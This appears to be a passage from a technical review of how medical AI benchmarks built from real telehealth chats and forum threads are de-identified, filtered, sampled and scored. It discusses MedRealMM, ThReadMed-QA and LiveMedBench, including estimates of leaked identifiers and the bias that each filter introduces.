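### China's rules

Many of the largest telehealth collections come from China, where the Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021. The law draws a similar distinction, but its terms can confuse an American reader. It still counts "de-identified" information, which can't identify a person without additional information, as personal information. It doesn't cover "anonymised" information, which can't identify a person and can't be restored to a form that does. The law treats medical information as sensitive and sets stricter conditions for handling it, including separate consent where consent is the legal basis. National standards such as GB/T 37964 on de-identification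 and GB/T 39725 on health data security give technical guidance.

Zhou and colleagues describe the MedRealMM consultations as de-identified, but patients can ask for their cases to be removed, so JD Health must still be able to trace at least some released cases to their patients. On a strict reading, the dataset is therefore still personal information for JD Health. It is less clear whether it is also personal information for a researcher who has only the masked version.

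### How MedRealMM's builders masked a consultation

Before masking anything, Zhou and colleagues discarded the cases that depended on a full-face photograph, so they did not have to decide whether a half-covered face was anonymous enough.

They then masked the text with two kinds of tool. Pattern-matching rules found identifiers with a regular form, such as phone numbers. A language model looked for identifiers in unusual contexts, such as a relative's name in a complaint about a pharmacy. The software replaced each identifier with a label for its type, such as [NAME] or [HOSPITAL].

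The list of details to remove covered names, contact details, hospitals, full dates, web addresses, places smaller than a city, and government ID, record, insurance and order numbers. The team left in age, sex, the main complaint and how long the symptoms had lasted, because a doctor needs them. The list is in some ways stricter than Safe Harbor, since it also covers doctors' names, but Safe Harbor would have removed the city too.

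Images need more work because patients' photos contain identifiers in several places. A lab report may have a name at the top, a barcode beside it and a doctor's signature at the bottom. A phone snapshot of an X-ray on a screen also captures the name and date that hospital software prints over the picture. A photo of a rash may show an addressed envelope on the table in the background. Zhou and colleagues covered all such details with solid black rectangles instead of blurring them, because software can sometimes reverse blurring. They also deleted the metadata that a phone stores inside a photo, which often includes when and where it was taken.

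A builder could avoid this work by leaving out images, as Yan and colleagues did for LiveMedBench. But a telehealth benchmark would lose a lot of useful information. In mid-2026, the leading models scored 14 to 20 points higher on MedRealMM with the patients' photos than without them.

Human reviewers then checked every masked case twice, once for leftover identifiers and once to make sure it still made clinical sense. A second annotator rechecked a random tenth of the approved cases, plus every case from pediatrics, mental health, reproductive health, cancer and infectious disease. A leak would probably do the most harm in those areas.

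This is a careful protocol, but Zhou and colleagues don't say who hosted Gemini 3 Pro, the commercial model that read and masked the original chats, or what the host could keep. If the chats left China for masking, the country's rules on exporting personal information would matter too. A private deployment that stored nothing would remove most of the privacy concern.

The instructions for MedRealMM's LLM judge include fields for the patient's age, sex, department and time of payment. Zhou and colleagues don't say how precise the payment time is or whether the released files contain it. An exact time could let someone with access to the patient's bank statement find the right case, even if every date in the conversation is masked. Builders can easily overlook a field like this because it isn't part of the conversation.

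### How many identifiers get through

Zhou and colleagues don't report how many identifiers their software missed, or how many leaks the second annotator found, but we can estimate the likely scale of the problem using assumed figures.

Suppose each of the 5,620 cases contains four identifiers, and the masking tool has 99% recall, which means it finds 99 of every 100. It would miss about 225 of the 22,480 identifiers. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four identifiers in a case are masked is 0.99⁴, or 96.06%. The other 3.94% of cases, about 221, would each contain at least one unmasked identifier.

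Misses probably aren't independent, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may fail every time it appears. If the tool missed all four identifiers in every affected case, the 225 missed identifiers would be in only about 56 cases, though each of those patients would be much easier to find. The number of missed identifiers also depends heavily on the tool's recall. It would be 1,124 at 95% recall and about 22 at 99.9%. Human reviewers who caught nine in ten of the 225 would also reduce the number to about 22.

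A builder can estimate how many cases still leak identifying details by checking a sample. Suppose an annotator rechecks a random tenth of the set, 562 of 5,620 cases, and finds no leaks. The set almost certainly doesn't contain 221 leaking cases, because about 22 of them should have been in the sample, but it could contain a smaller number. Each leaking case has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that 28 leaking cases are all left out is 0.9^28, or about 5%. The usual rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the sample size, gives a similar limit of 0.53%, or 30 cases. The builder can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 30 leaking cases remain.

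To be equally confident that fewer than three remain, the annotator would have to recheck about 63% of the set. These figures assume that the annotator notices every leak. If the annotator spots only four in five, a recheck that finds no leaks is still compatible with about 35 leaking cases. For a set of this size, it may be simpler to have a second person read everything.

### What masking does to the clinical content

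A de-identification tool that removes too much protects patients well but damages the test case by deleting clinical information. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) surveyed studies that used language models for de-identification and found only one earlier study that had checked whether clinical information survived.

They also found the published results hard to compare because the studies used different data, prompts and measures. Two studies tested GPT-4 without worked examples on what appears to be the same well-known set of clinical notes. One reported 99% accuracy and the other 41%.

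Accuracy is a poor measure of de-identification because most words aren't identifiers. In one dataset that Aghakasiri and colleagues used, about 5% of the words were sensitive, so a tool that removed nothing would have been about 95% accurate.

The team then ran its own tests on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The tools included Deidentify, an open-source program; ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical notes; and Llama 3.3, a general language model released in December 2024. For each tool, a computer scientist and a physician read 500 randomly chosen wrong redactions, where the tool had changed something that wasn't on the list of identifiers. They marked those that altered clinically relevant information.

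| Tool | Identifiers found in letters | Identifiers found in summaries | Clinically relevant errors per 500, letters | Clinically relevant errors per 500, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deidentify (adjusted for the letters) | 84% | 83% | 22 | 444 |
| ClinicalBERT (with a second tool, Presidio, for the letters) | 96% | 95% | 14 | 263 |
| Llama 3.3 | 99% | 94% | 89 | 252 |

The physicians judged most of the clinically relevant errors serious, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. For example, removing "stop" from "stop smoking" reverses the advice.

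Llama appears to have damaged less clinical information in the letters than the other tools did, even though it has the highest error rate in the letters column. The other tools made far more wrong redactions overall, but mostly of harmless details such as clinic names, which lowers their error rates. Multiplying each tool's error rate by its total number of wrong redactions gives about two clinically relevant errors per letter for Llama and about four for each of the others. In a hand-labelled sample of 20 letters, Llama had altered clinical information in 21 of roughly 400 short passages, the ClinicalBERT combination in 26 and Deidentify in 42.

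ClinicalBERT's good results on the discharge summaries also call for some caution because it was trained on MIMIC notes. All the tools did worse on longer documents, which is a problem for anyone working with whole charts. Newer models may well do better than Llama 3.3, but a builder would have to test them on a sample of the actual data.

Checking every redaction by hand is slow, so Aghakasiri and colleagues propose an automatic measure, Clinical Information Retention Evaluation (CIRE). Their software aligns the original and masked texts, cuts both into pieces of 20 words or word fragments, and asks a language model whether each pair has a clinically meaningful difference. The score is the share of pairs without one. On the full set of letters, the three tools scored 90%, 95% and 93%, in the order of the table. The team reports an average loss of about 5%, but the average loss across these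 three scores is about 7%.

CIRE agreed with human labels much better than an older measure, which compares the diagnosis codes that software predicts from the text before and after masking. The older measure misses any change that doesn't affect the codes, such as a lost drug dose. But on a hand-labelled sample of discharge summaries masked by Llama, 64 of CIRE's 72 warnings were false alarms, so it is more useful for choosing which passages a clinician should read first than for ranking tools whose scores are a few points apart.

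Lost clinical information can make scoring unfair. If a tool deletes a drug name and the rubric gives points for spotting an interaction with that drug, every model loses those points. Zhou and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by masking the conversations before writing the rubrics. Their comparison of models with the platform's doctors may still be somewhat unfair, because the doctors saw the patients' photos before parts were covered.

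### Placeholders, substitutes and dates

The builder also has to decide what to replace each identifier with. In an invented message, a patient writes, "I'm Anna Reyes. Dr Holt took out my gallbladder on 3 March and I've had a fever since 9 March." The builder could mask these names and dates in at least three ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Typed placeholders | I'm [NAME]. Dr [NAME] took out my gallbladder on [DATE] and I've had a fever since [DATE]. |
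| Realistic substitutes, with dates moved 40 days | I'm Laura Bennett. Dr Singh took out my gallbladder on 12 April and I've had a fever since 18 April. |
| Placeholders with numbered days | I'm [NAME]. Dr [NAME] took out my gallbladder on [DAY 0] and I've had a fever since [DAY 6]. |

Placeholders show what was removed, and reviewers can spot leaks easily because a real name stands out among the brackets. Anyone trying to identify the patient can spot it just as easily. If the tool missed one "Anna" in a later message, a reader of the first version would know it was the patient's name. In the second version, "Anna" would be one of several names, and the reader couldn't tell which was real.

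Substitutes also keep the text natural. A model can probably recognize a message full of brackets as coming from a research dataset, and may behave differently as a result. But the same person needs the same substitute throughout, and a made-up town can mislead a model if it is placed in an area with malaria. The labels on identifiers also have to be right. Aghakasiri and colleagues used a program called Faker to fill the placeholders in their discharge summaries with invented details, and found that some of the original labels were wrong, such as names marked as addresses. They also examined 2,000 places where a tool's output differed from the labels. In 90 of them, the label was on an ordinary word that wasn't an identifier.

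A builder can get most of the benefit of both methods by masking identifying details with placeholders, having reviewers look for leaks, and then replacing the placeholders with substitutes.

Dates carry more clinical information than names do. A fever that begins six days after an operation suggests an infection, while one on the first evening often passes by itself. If every date is replaced with [DATE], a model can't tell the two apart. Date shifting preserves the intervals by moving all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. MIMIC-IV shifts dates into the future this way, so researchers can't tell whether two patients were in hospital at the same time, and they know the real year only to within a few years.

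Shifting dates can hide the season and year, which affect diagnosis. A runny nose suggests hay fever more strongly in April than in December, and a cough in March 2020 could suggest COVID-19. A model may also apply today's guidelines to a patient whose doctor followed older ones. Because HHS doesn't allow derivatives of the listed identifiers under Safe Harbor, a cautious American hospital would ask an expert to approve shifted dates. Numbered days are probably the best choice for a short telehealth chat, because they preserve the gaps between events without revealing the dates. Shifted dates work better for long charts, since record software and the models that use it are designed for calendar dates.

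### Identifying a patient from the story

A case with no direct identifiers can still point to one person. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous insurance data. She matched the ZIP code, birth date and sex in the data with a public voter list.

Rare diseases make patients easier to identify. A city of a million people has perhaps 7,000 women aged 34. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the expected number of them with it is 0.7, so a 34-year-old woman with the disease is quite likely to be the only one there. In a city of 20 million, there would be about 14. MedRealMM's rule of masking only places smaller than a city therefore protects a patient in Shanghai much better than one in a small city.

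Conversations contain more indirectly identifying details than tables do. HHS warns that a doctor's notes on a patient's history or lifestyle may be enough to identify the patient, and patients' own messages often reveal more. A woman might write that her hands crack and bleed at the bakery, that they got worse after the oven fire last spring, and that she can't keep cream on them with newborn twins. She has given no name, number or address, but many of her neighbours would recognise her.

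A patient's message that mentions a bakery, a fire and newborn twins could identify her even if it contains no names, and software that searches for names won't find anything to remove. A person has to decide which details the answer depends on. "Bakery" should stay, because flour and frequent washing can both cause hand eczema. The fire can go, and "newborn twins" could become "a young baby". After changing details like these, or clinical values, as PhysicianBench did, the team has to check that the reference standard still fits the case.

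Language models have made it easier for strangers to identify people. Since 2023, researchers have shown that models can guess a writer's location, age and occupation from ordinary posts, and more recently that they can match some pseudonymous accounts to named profiles on other sites. This used to take an investigator hours per person. These results mostly involve people who have written a lot online, so the danger is lower for a patient with a single masked consultation of seven or so messages. That patient is more likely to be identified by a relative, colleague or ex-partner who already knows some of the details, and removing names offers little protection against this.

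Before release, a builder can test whether patients are still identifiable by giving a sample of masked cases to a model with web search and asking it to identify them. The test has to run on a service that is permitted to receive the data, and the search queries must not reveal anything sensitive.

### Tracing forum posts by search

Forum posts can be traced more simply, because the original is usually still online. Anyone who searches for a distinctive sentence from a test case, in quotation marks, will probably find the thread and the poster's username, which leads to the person's other posts. Masking a hospital's name in the benchmark does little when the same search finds the unmasked version. Deleting the original post may not help either, since other sites keep copies of Reddit.

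LiveMedBench's software rewrites patients' posts, so searching for the rewritten text won't find the original thread. A search by meaning still might, especially if the case is unusual. Rewriting also loses the patient's own wording, which is a major reason for using real posts. ThReadMed-QA keeps whole threads with their follow-up questions, so its cases are more natural but probably easier to trace.

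Before releasing a forum benchmark, the builder could take a hundred random cases, search for one distinctive sentence from each, and report how many searches find the original thread. If most do, calling the set de-identified would be misleading, and "public posts with usernames removed" would be a fairer description. The builder might also leave out threads about subjects such as abortion, HIV or suicide, where a poster who is recognised could lose a job or a relationship.

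## Filtering and sampling conversations

Masking is slow, so it makes sense to discard unusable conversations first, as Zhou and colleagues did for MedRealMM. Raw logs contain many conversations in which the patient cancels, the doctor doesn't reply, or nothing medical is discussed. But every filter also removes certain patients and problems, and someone who sees only the finished benchmark can't tell which ones are missing.

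### MedRealMM: chats with photos

Zhou and colleagues started with JD Health consultations from 2025 and 2026. They required each consultation to include an image so that every case would contain visual evidence. They give only a general reason for the other rules in the table, which is to remove chats that were too short, cut off or otherwise unsuitable for evaluation. They don't discuss which patients each rule removes, so the last column is a guess.

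| Rule for keeping a chat | Likely purpose | What it probably removes |
|---|---|---|
| The patient sent at least one medical image | To test models on words and pictures together | Problems with nothing to photograph, such as low mood or a new headache |
| 5 to 30 turns | To leave enough conversation to work with, but not too much | Quick questions, emergencies sent straight to hospital, and long, tangled histories |
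| No more than 4,000 characters | To keep cases a manageable size | Patients who write at length or have several problems |
| No more than half the messages from one side | To drop monologues | Patients who send many short messages |
| Not cancelled before any diagnostic discussion | To drop chats with nothing to assess | Patients who gave up waiting or went elsewhere |

Only images that the patient uploaded count, not stickers, emojis or pictures that the platform inserted. Photos of lab reports, prescriptions and scans qualify, so the set isn't limited to visible problems, though it favours people who have already had a test.

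When the software later chooses where to cut each chat, it also discards any chat in which the photos never matter to the doctor's next reply. This helps explain why the leading models scored so much higher with the photos than without them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gain fits how they selected cases, and a random sample of JD Health's consultations would presumably show a smaller gain.

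The length limits probably keep typical chats and remove very short and very long ones. *MedConsultBench* (2026), which draws on 35,792 real online consultations in 17 departments, reports an average of 13.1 messages per consultation.

Taken literally, the rule against one-sided chats keeps only chats in which the patient and the doctor sent exactly the same number of messages, so a chat of 13 messages could never pass. The software presumably allowed some margin. The size of that margin matters because Zhou and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for leaving out patients who write in fragments. A patient who sends "it itches", "mostly at night" and "both feet now" as three messages will quickly have sent more than half of the total, so a narrow margin could exclude these patients too.

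After filtering, Zhou and colleagues sampled by department. JD Health's traffic is heavily skewed towards dermatology, internal medicine and pediatrics, so a simple random sample would have contained very few cases from most other departments. They capped the number of chats from busy departments and took a larger share of the chats from rare ones.

In a hypothetical example, 200,000 dermatology chats pass the filters and the builder takes 600, so each has a 0.3% chance of selection. Only 100 rheumatology chats pass and the builder takes 60, so each has a 60% chance, 200 times as high. The builder can then draw some conclusions about rheumatology, but the benchmark's overall score no longer reflects performance on the platform's ordinary traffic unless someone reweights it. Even after oversampling, some of MedRealMM's 64 departments have so few cases that Zhou and colleagues advise caution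 about those departments' scores.

They don't publish the caps, the sampling rates, or the number of chats each filter removed, so readers can't tell whether the image rule removed half of the chats or nearly all of them.

### ThReadMed-QA: from posts to conversations

Munnangi and Savage started with about 1.8 million posts on r/AskDocs and removed those that had no comments, were written by bots, had fewer than five words or contained only an image. They then looked for conversations in which the poster asked a question, a verified professional answered, and the poster replied with more questions.

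Replies on Reddit form a tree, because several people can answer the same post and each answer can start its own conversation. For each post, the team's software kept the branch whose first medical answer overlapped most with the post's wording. This keeps the conversation on topic, but it may also favour a doctor who accepts the poster's own explanation over one who suspects something else. If someone asks what to take for heartburn, a reply about heartburn remedies shares more words with the post than one asking whether the pain comes on when climbing stairs, a possible sign of heart disease.

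Munnangi and Savage also required at least two follow-up questions, because they wanted to test models on extended conversations. That left 9,741 threads containing 37,191 questions, or about one thread for every 185 posts. The rule excludes people who were satisfied with the first answer and people who never got one. The rest are probably more worried, more confused or more persistent than the average poster.

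### What the fully answered filter removes

The team scores each model by comparing its answers with those of the professionals, so a question that no professional answered has no reference standard. Munnangi and Savage therefore kept only threads in which every question had a professional's answer. This left 2,437 threads (25%) containing 8,204 questions.

The filter removed long threads much more often than short ones. A turn here is one of the poster's questions with its answer. Threads with four or more turns made up 38.9% of the set before the filter and 25.5% after it. The counts in the table are derived from the published figures.

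| Turns in the thread | Threads before | Threads after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,949 | 1,815 | 31% |
| 4 | 2,069 | 437 | 21% |
| 5 or more | 1,723 | 185 | 11% |
| All | 9,741 | 2,437 | 25% |

Longer threads are less likely to be fully answered, partly because each extra question is another that may go unanswered. Professionals answered 58.1% of all questions. If each question independently had that chance of being answered, about 20% of three-turn threads would be fully answered (0.581³), but only about 7% of five-turn threads (0.581⁵). The real shares are higher, probably because a doctor who has already replied twice is likely to reply again, but they also fall as threads get longer.

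Most of the excluded threads seem to have been dropped because no professional answered the last question. This was the case in 7,241 threads, which leaves 2,500, only 63 more than the final set of 2,437. Some of these last "questions" may not have needed an answer, since Munnangi and Savage mention that patients' turns include remarks such as "That makes sense". A thread that ended with the poster saying thank you could then fail the filter, even though the consultation had gone well.

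Other threads may have ended because the question was too hard or needed a physical examination, or because the doctor had logged off. If doctors tended to skip hard questions, the filter leaves the benchmark with easier questions than the forum as a whole. Munnangi and Savage don't compare the topics or difficulty of the kept and discarded threads, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Cutting each thread after its last answered question would keep many of the longer threads in the dataset. The team mentions trimming threads but doesn't explain how. If some of the remaining three-turn threads were once longer, the shares in the table are only approximate. Another option is to pay a panel of doctors to answer a sample of the unanswered questions. This costs more, but it would show whether models do worse on the questions that the forum's doctors didn't answer.

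The published scores come from a test set of 238 threads, which the team balanced by length. About 46% of these have four or more turns, a higher share than in the larger sets of 9,741 and 2,437 threads. The balancing makes sense for a study of how models handle long conversations, but the average score is based on a mix of threads that doesn't match the forum or either larger set.

### LiveMedBench: from threads to written cases

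Unlike the other two teams, Yan and colleagues use software to rewrite every thread they keep. They start with posts from January 2023 onwards that have at least one reply from a verified doctor. A post must also contain a term from one of three World Health Organization codebooks, which cover diseases, functioning and treatments. This could exclude patients who describe their symptoms only in everyday language, but probably not many, since words like "pain" and "cough" are also medical terms.

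Three language-model agents, each with its own instructions, then process the thread.

The Screener extracts the facts about the patient, the main question and the doctor's advice, and drops any thread that lacks one of the three. The Validator, a larger model, checks whether the question is a proper medical one, whether the patient has given enough information to answer it, and whether published evidence supports the advice. The Controller compares the extracted facts and advice with the original thread and rejects the case if they include anything that isn't in the thread. For each case that passes, it writes a narrative and a piece of advice to go with the question.

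The Controller's check is sensible, since the Screener could easily add a drug dose that nobody mentioned. But a case can pass the check and still be very different from what the patient wrote.

In an invented thread, a woman writes, "Sorry to bother you all, I'm panicking a bit. My head's been pounding since Tuesday. Should I be scared?" A doctor asks whether she has started any new medicines. She says she started the contraceptive pill last month and sees flashing lights before the pain. The doctor tells her to stop the pill and see someone promptly, because some types of pill raise the risk of stroke in people with this kind of migraine.

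LiveMedBench's version might read: "A woman has had a severe headache since Tuesday, preceded by flashing lights. She began taking the contraceptive pill last month. What could be causing the headache, and does it need urgent care?" This is true to the thread, but it tells the model about the pill at the start, whereas the doctor learned about it only by asking about medicines. Because the version doesn't keep the order of the conversation, it can't be used to test whether the model would have asked.

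The woman's fear is also gone, because the Screener is instructed to remove greetings, thanks and "emotional fluff", and to turn a worry into an explicit question. In Yan and colleagues' example, "I am worried about this lump" becomes a question about what might have caused the lump and whether it needs urgent care. A model therefore never has to work out what a frightened person is asking. These instructions are hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that they retain "real-world noise to test model robustness".

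They rewrite the forum threads, which are noisy and unstructured, so that each case is coherent and makes sense on its own. This is reasonable for a benchmark that gives each model one chance to answer, because a grader can't fairly mark a reply to half a conversation. But it tests whether a model can answer a tidy summary of a patient's problem, which is a narrower skill than handling the patient's own messages.

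### Cases that the Validator rejects

The Validator checks whether the patient has said enough by listing the facts needed for a safe answer and calculating the share that appears in the extracted narrative. It keeps the case only if that share is above 0.5. The example in its instructions lists four facts for a headache: when it started, how bad it is, how often it comes and what sets it off. The patient must give at least three of these, because two would score exactly 0.5.

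The sufficiency check keeps out unanswerable cases, but it also removes many that would test whether a model requests more information when needed. Requesting missing information is the main theme of only 4.5% of LiveMedBench's cases, and the check may be part of the reason.

The veto on advice probably has a larger effect. For each piece of advice, the software searches clinical guidelines, PubMed and other medical references, and the Validator scores the advice against the retrieved passages. The score is 1 if the passages support the advice, 0.5 if they don't mention it but it is standard and safe, and 0 if they contradict it. A single 0 removes the whole case. The overall score must also be above 0.5, so if it is an average, the passages must support at least one piece of advice. A case with good advice about a rare condition could therefore be removed just because little evidence exists.

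A veto is useful because the rubric is based on the doctor's advice. If that advice is wrong, models gain points for repeating the mistake and lose points for getting it right. Checking the advice with software is also much cheaper than employing doctors to read every new thread. Yan and colleagues add cases every week and argue that extensive human annotation is too expensive to scale.

But doctors sometimes depart from a guideline because it doesn't suit the patient. A doctor might advise an 88-year-old who keeps falling to cut back on blood pressure tablets, even though meeting the general target for adults would require more. If the software retrieves a passage about the general target, the Validator may flag a contradiction and discard the case. The passage might also be out of date, or the Validator might misread it.

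Yan and colleagues' own results suggest that cases in which a doctor had a good reason to depart from a guideline are valuable. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the causes of failure in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. Between 35% and 48% of the failures came from ignoring or failing to use patient details, and another 22% to 32% came from applying guidelines too broadly or rigidly. Cases with justified departures would test this second weakness directly, but the veto is likely to remove them.

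The veto might work better for sorting cases than for deleting them. Doctors could read the contradicted cases, discard those with bad advice, and keep those where the original doctor had a good reason. If there are too many to read, they could read a random sample to estimate how often the veto is wrong.

The two physicians who checked a sample of 50 finished cases approved at least 98% of the narratives and of the advice. This is good evidence that the kept cases make clinical sense. It doesn't show how many good cases the agents discarded, and Yan and colleagues give no count of discarded threads in the paper or on the project's website. The physicians' ratings also can't show what the rewriting lost, because clear medical histories score higher on the rating scale.

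### What to log at each step

*The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* sets a standard for researchers who study routine health records. They should report how many people remain at each stage and why the others dropped out, including any filtering for data quality or availability. Benchmark builders could do the same with little extra work, since their software has to count the cases anyway.

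Existing benchmarks are often poorly documented. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, assessed 56 medical benchmarks and judged 66% insufficiently diverse or representative. They also found that 55% had no clear data audit or expert review. A language model suggested the scores and three researchers corrected them, using only public documents, so a benchmark could lose points for work that its builders did but never described. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) would probably consider those deductions fair. Their recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which drew on more than 350 contributors from 58 countries, treat missing information about a dataset's limitations as a limitation in itself.

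A filter can change who is in the set as well as how many, so counts alone aren't enough. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that tracks both. In its main example, a team studying sepsis keeps only intensive care patients who had a particular heart test. The number of patients falls from 17,161 to 1,094, their average age rises from 64.6 to 69.1, and the share who are white rises from 78.0% to 85.3%. The rule doesn't use age or race, but it selects patients whose doctors ordered the test. MedRealMM's image rule also requires a particular kind of data, and it may well have had similar side effects.

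Equiflow measures each change as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups divided by their typical spread. For ThReadMed-QA's share of threads with four or more turns, the calculation is:

(0.389 − 0.255) ÷ √[(0.389 × 0.611 + 0.255 × 0.745) ÷ 2] = 0.29

Ellen and colleagues suggest that a value above 0.1 may indicate a meaningful change, though they warn that the right threshold depends on the question. By that measure, the fully answered filter changed conversation length considerably. A builder should run the same comparison for age, sex, department, language and urgency wherever the source records them, and report how often each is missing.

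The log should also give each rule exactly as the software applied it. MedRealMM's short description of its rule on one-sided chats, for example, can leave readers unsure how the rule was applied. If a language model made the decision, the builder needs to record the model's version, its instructions and any threshold. The order of the filters also affects the counts, because a chat that fails two rules counts only against the first, which makes the second look more lenient than it is. Recording every rule that each chat fails solves this. For sampling, the log should give the number of eligible cases in each department and the number sampled, so that others can reweight the scores.

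The most useful entry is probably a check on the discarded cases, which none of the three teams reports. Zhou and colleagues had physicians review 200 of the points at which they cut the conversations. The physicians rejected only one, but all 200 were in chats that the software had kept. Suppose a veto removes 2,000 cases, and doctors who read a random 100 of them find sound advice in 30. The best estimate is that the veto removed 600 good cases, with a plausible range of about 420 to 800. The builder could then decide whether to loosen the rule.

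If a builder rewrites conversations, keeping a secure copy of the original text linked to each case lets approved researchers check what changed. The public log should contain only counts, with very small groups reported as "fewer than 10", because a single discarded case from a rare department could identify a patient.

Each new version of the benchmark needs its own log. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of the medical calculation benchmark MedCalc-Bench, found that the benchmark's release notes listed bug fixes and replaced patient notes but didn't explain how the exclusion rules or the mix of cases had changed. When a model's score changes between two such versions, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the cases.

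## Testing a model on a conversation that has already taken place

After choosing the conversations, the builder has to put the model in the doctor's place. This is difficult because the patient wrote each message to a human clinician, often in answer to a question that the model might not ask.

In an invented chat, a man tells an online doctor that he has had a dry cough for three weeks. The doctor asks whether he has started any new medicines, and he answers, "Yes, ramipril, about a month ago." The doctor explains that this blood pressure drug often causes a cough and suggests asking his family doctor about a different one. The man then writes, "How long will the cough last after I switch?"

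Suppose a model receives the man's first message, replies that most coughs follow a cold, and asks whether he smokes. The next message in the log is still "Yes, ramipril, about a month ago." His "Yes" now seems to mean that he smokes, and the model has learned about the ramipril without asking. If the model then works out the cause, it gets credit for a question that the doctor asked. If it doesn't, the man's last message will still ask about a switch that the model never suggested.

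Some builders cut the conversation just before one of the doctor's replies and test only what the model says at that point, so they don't need the patient to respond to it. Others replay the patient's messages in order and accept that some won't fit what the model has said. A third group replaces the original messages with a simulated patient who can answer whatever the model asks.

### Cutting at a decision point

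Zhou and colleagues cut the consultations in MedRealMM at a decision point that their software finds in the chat. They would have preferred to test whole consultations, but thought this would require simulated patients, which they distrust. At the decision point, the reply must call for clinical work, such as taking a history, weighing possible diagnoses or planning treatment, so a moment when the doctor only needs to say "I've sent the prescription" doesn't count. The photos the patient has sent so far must also be able to change what a good reply would say.

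Two language-model agents apply the criteria. The Cropper reads the whole chat and picks out the replies that involved clinical work. For each of these, the Verifier reads only what came before the reply and decides whether the photos matter. Both agents score each reply, and if several pass, the software keeps the one with the highest combined score. Hiding the rest of the chat from the Verifier is sensible, because a photo can look more important to someone who knows the diagnosis. But the Cropper sees how the chat ended, so hindsight may still influence the choice.

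In the physicians' check mentioned earlier, one of 200 chosen moments failed the two criteria. We can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 2.4% of all 5,620 chosen moments, or roughly 130, would fail the same check. But the physicians judged only whether each moment met the criteria, not whether it was typical of the doctor's work. Because the software keeps the highest-scoring moment, it probably favours the most demanding part of each chat, so a model that scores 50% on these moments may do better on ordinary messages.

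With this design, every message the model reads comes from the same real exchange, so each message fits what came before it. But the model writes only one reply. A good question can earn points under the rubric, but the test ends before the patient answers, so it can't show whether the model would have used the answer. It also can't show whether the model would later contradict itself or correct a mistake.

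The model also benefits from the history that a human doctor has already gathered. In the cough example, cutting the conversation before the doctor asks about medicines tests whether the model asks about them, while cutting it after the man answers tests only whether the model can link ramipril to his cough. Zhou and colleagues hope to allow several cut points per consultation, which would let them test both skills on the same patient, although each cut would need its own rubric.

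How much a one-reply test misses depends on how people use the service. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed chatbot logs from 956 patient visits, and 81.5% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. For a service like that, a one-reply test covers most conversations. But patients may stop after one reply because the chatbot didn't ask them anything.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom-checking agent. The versions that interviewed users about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis did substantially better than a version that let the user lead. The team relied on users' own reports of what was wrong with them, so the absolute accuracy is uncertain, but randomisation makes the comparison between versions fairly credible. A fixed transcript couldn't have shown this effect, because the interview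 changes what the patient says.

A test format can also prevent a model from asking questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) makes this objection to a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study suppressed clarifying questions and made the model choose one of four lettered options, which isn't how people use a health chatbot.

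### Replaying the patient's messages

Munnangi and Savage used the replay approach in ThReadMed-QA, whose 238 test threads contain 948 questions. Each model answered the poster's first question, then received the later questions one at a time, along with its own earlier answers. GPT-4o compared every answer with the forum doctor's and scored it 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct or 0 for wrong. The five models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

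The table gives the average scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For the last column, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors' real ones.

| Model | First question | Second | Third | Fourth to sixth | Third, after the doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
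| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 35.7 |

Every model scored lower on the third question than on the first. Claude Haiku fell by 25.0 points, GPT-5 by 16.2, and the other three by 7 to 9. Most of the loss came between the first question and the second, and scores barely changed after the third. The drop seems to come from some difference between follow-up and opening questions rather than from steady decay over a long conversation.

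An average doesn't show how much a model's scores vary within a thread, so Munnangi and Savage also calculate a consistency score. For each thread, they subtract the model's lowest score from its highest. They average these gaps across threads and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a model scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on one thread; 1, 0 and 0.5 on another; and 0.5 every time on a third. The gaps are 0.5, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so its consistency is 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

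Llama was the most consistent model, at 63.9, and Claude Haiku the least, at 45.2. A high score does not mean a model is accurate, since one that got every answer wrong would score 100. The share of threads in which a model gave both a fully correct answer and a wrong one is easier to interpret. It was 27.7% for Claude Haiku, 16.8% for GPT-5 and 8.0% for Llama.

### Whether one error leads to another

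The error propagation rate is how often a model gets a question wrong after getting the previous one wrong. GPT-5's rate was 38.6%. After a fully correct answer, it got the next question wrong 6.3% of the time, so an error was about six times as likely after a wrong answer. For the other models, this ratio ranged from 1.9 to 4.2. Munnangi and Savage describe this as a cascade, in which one failure contaminates the answers that follow.

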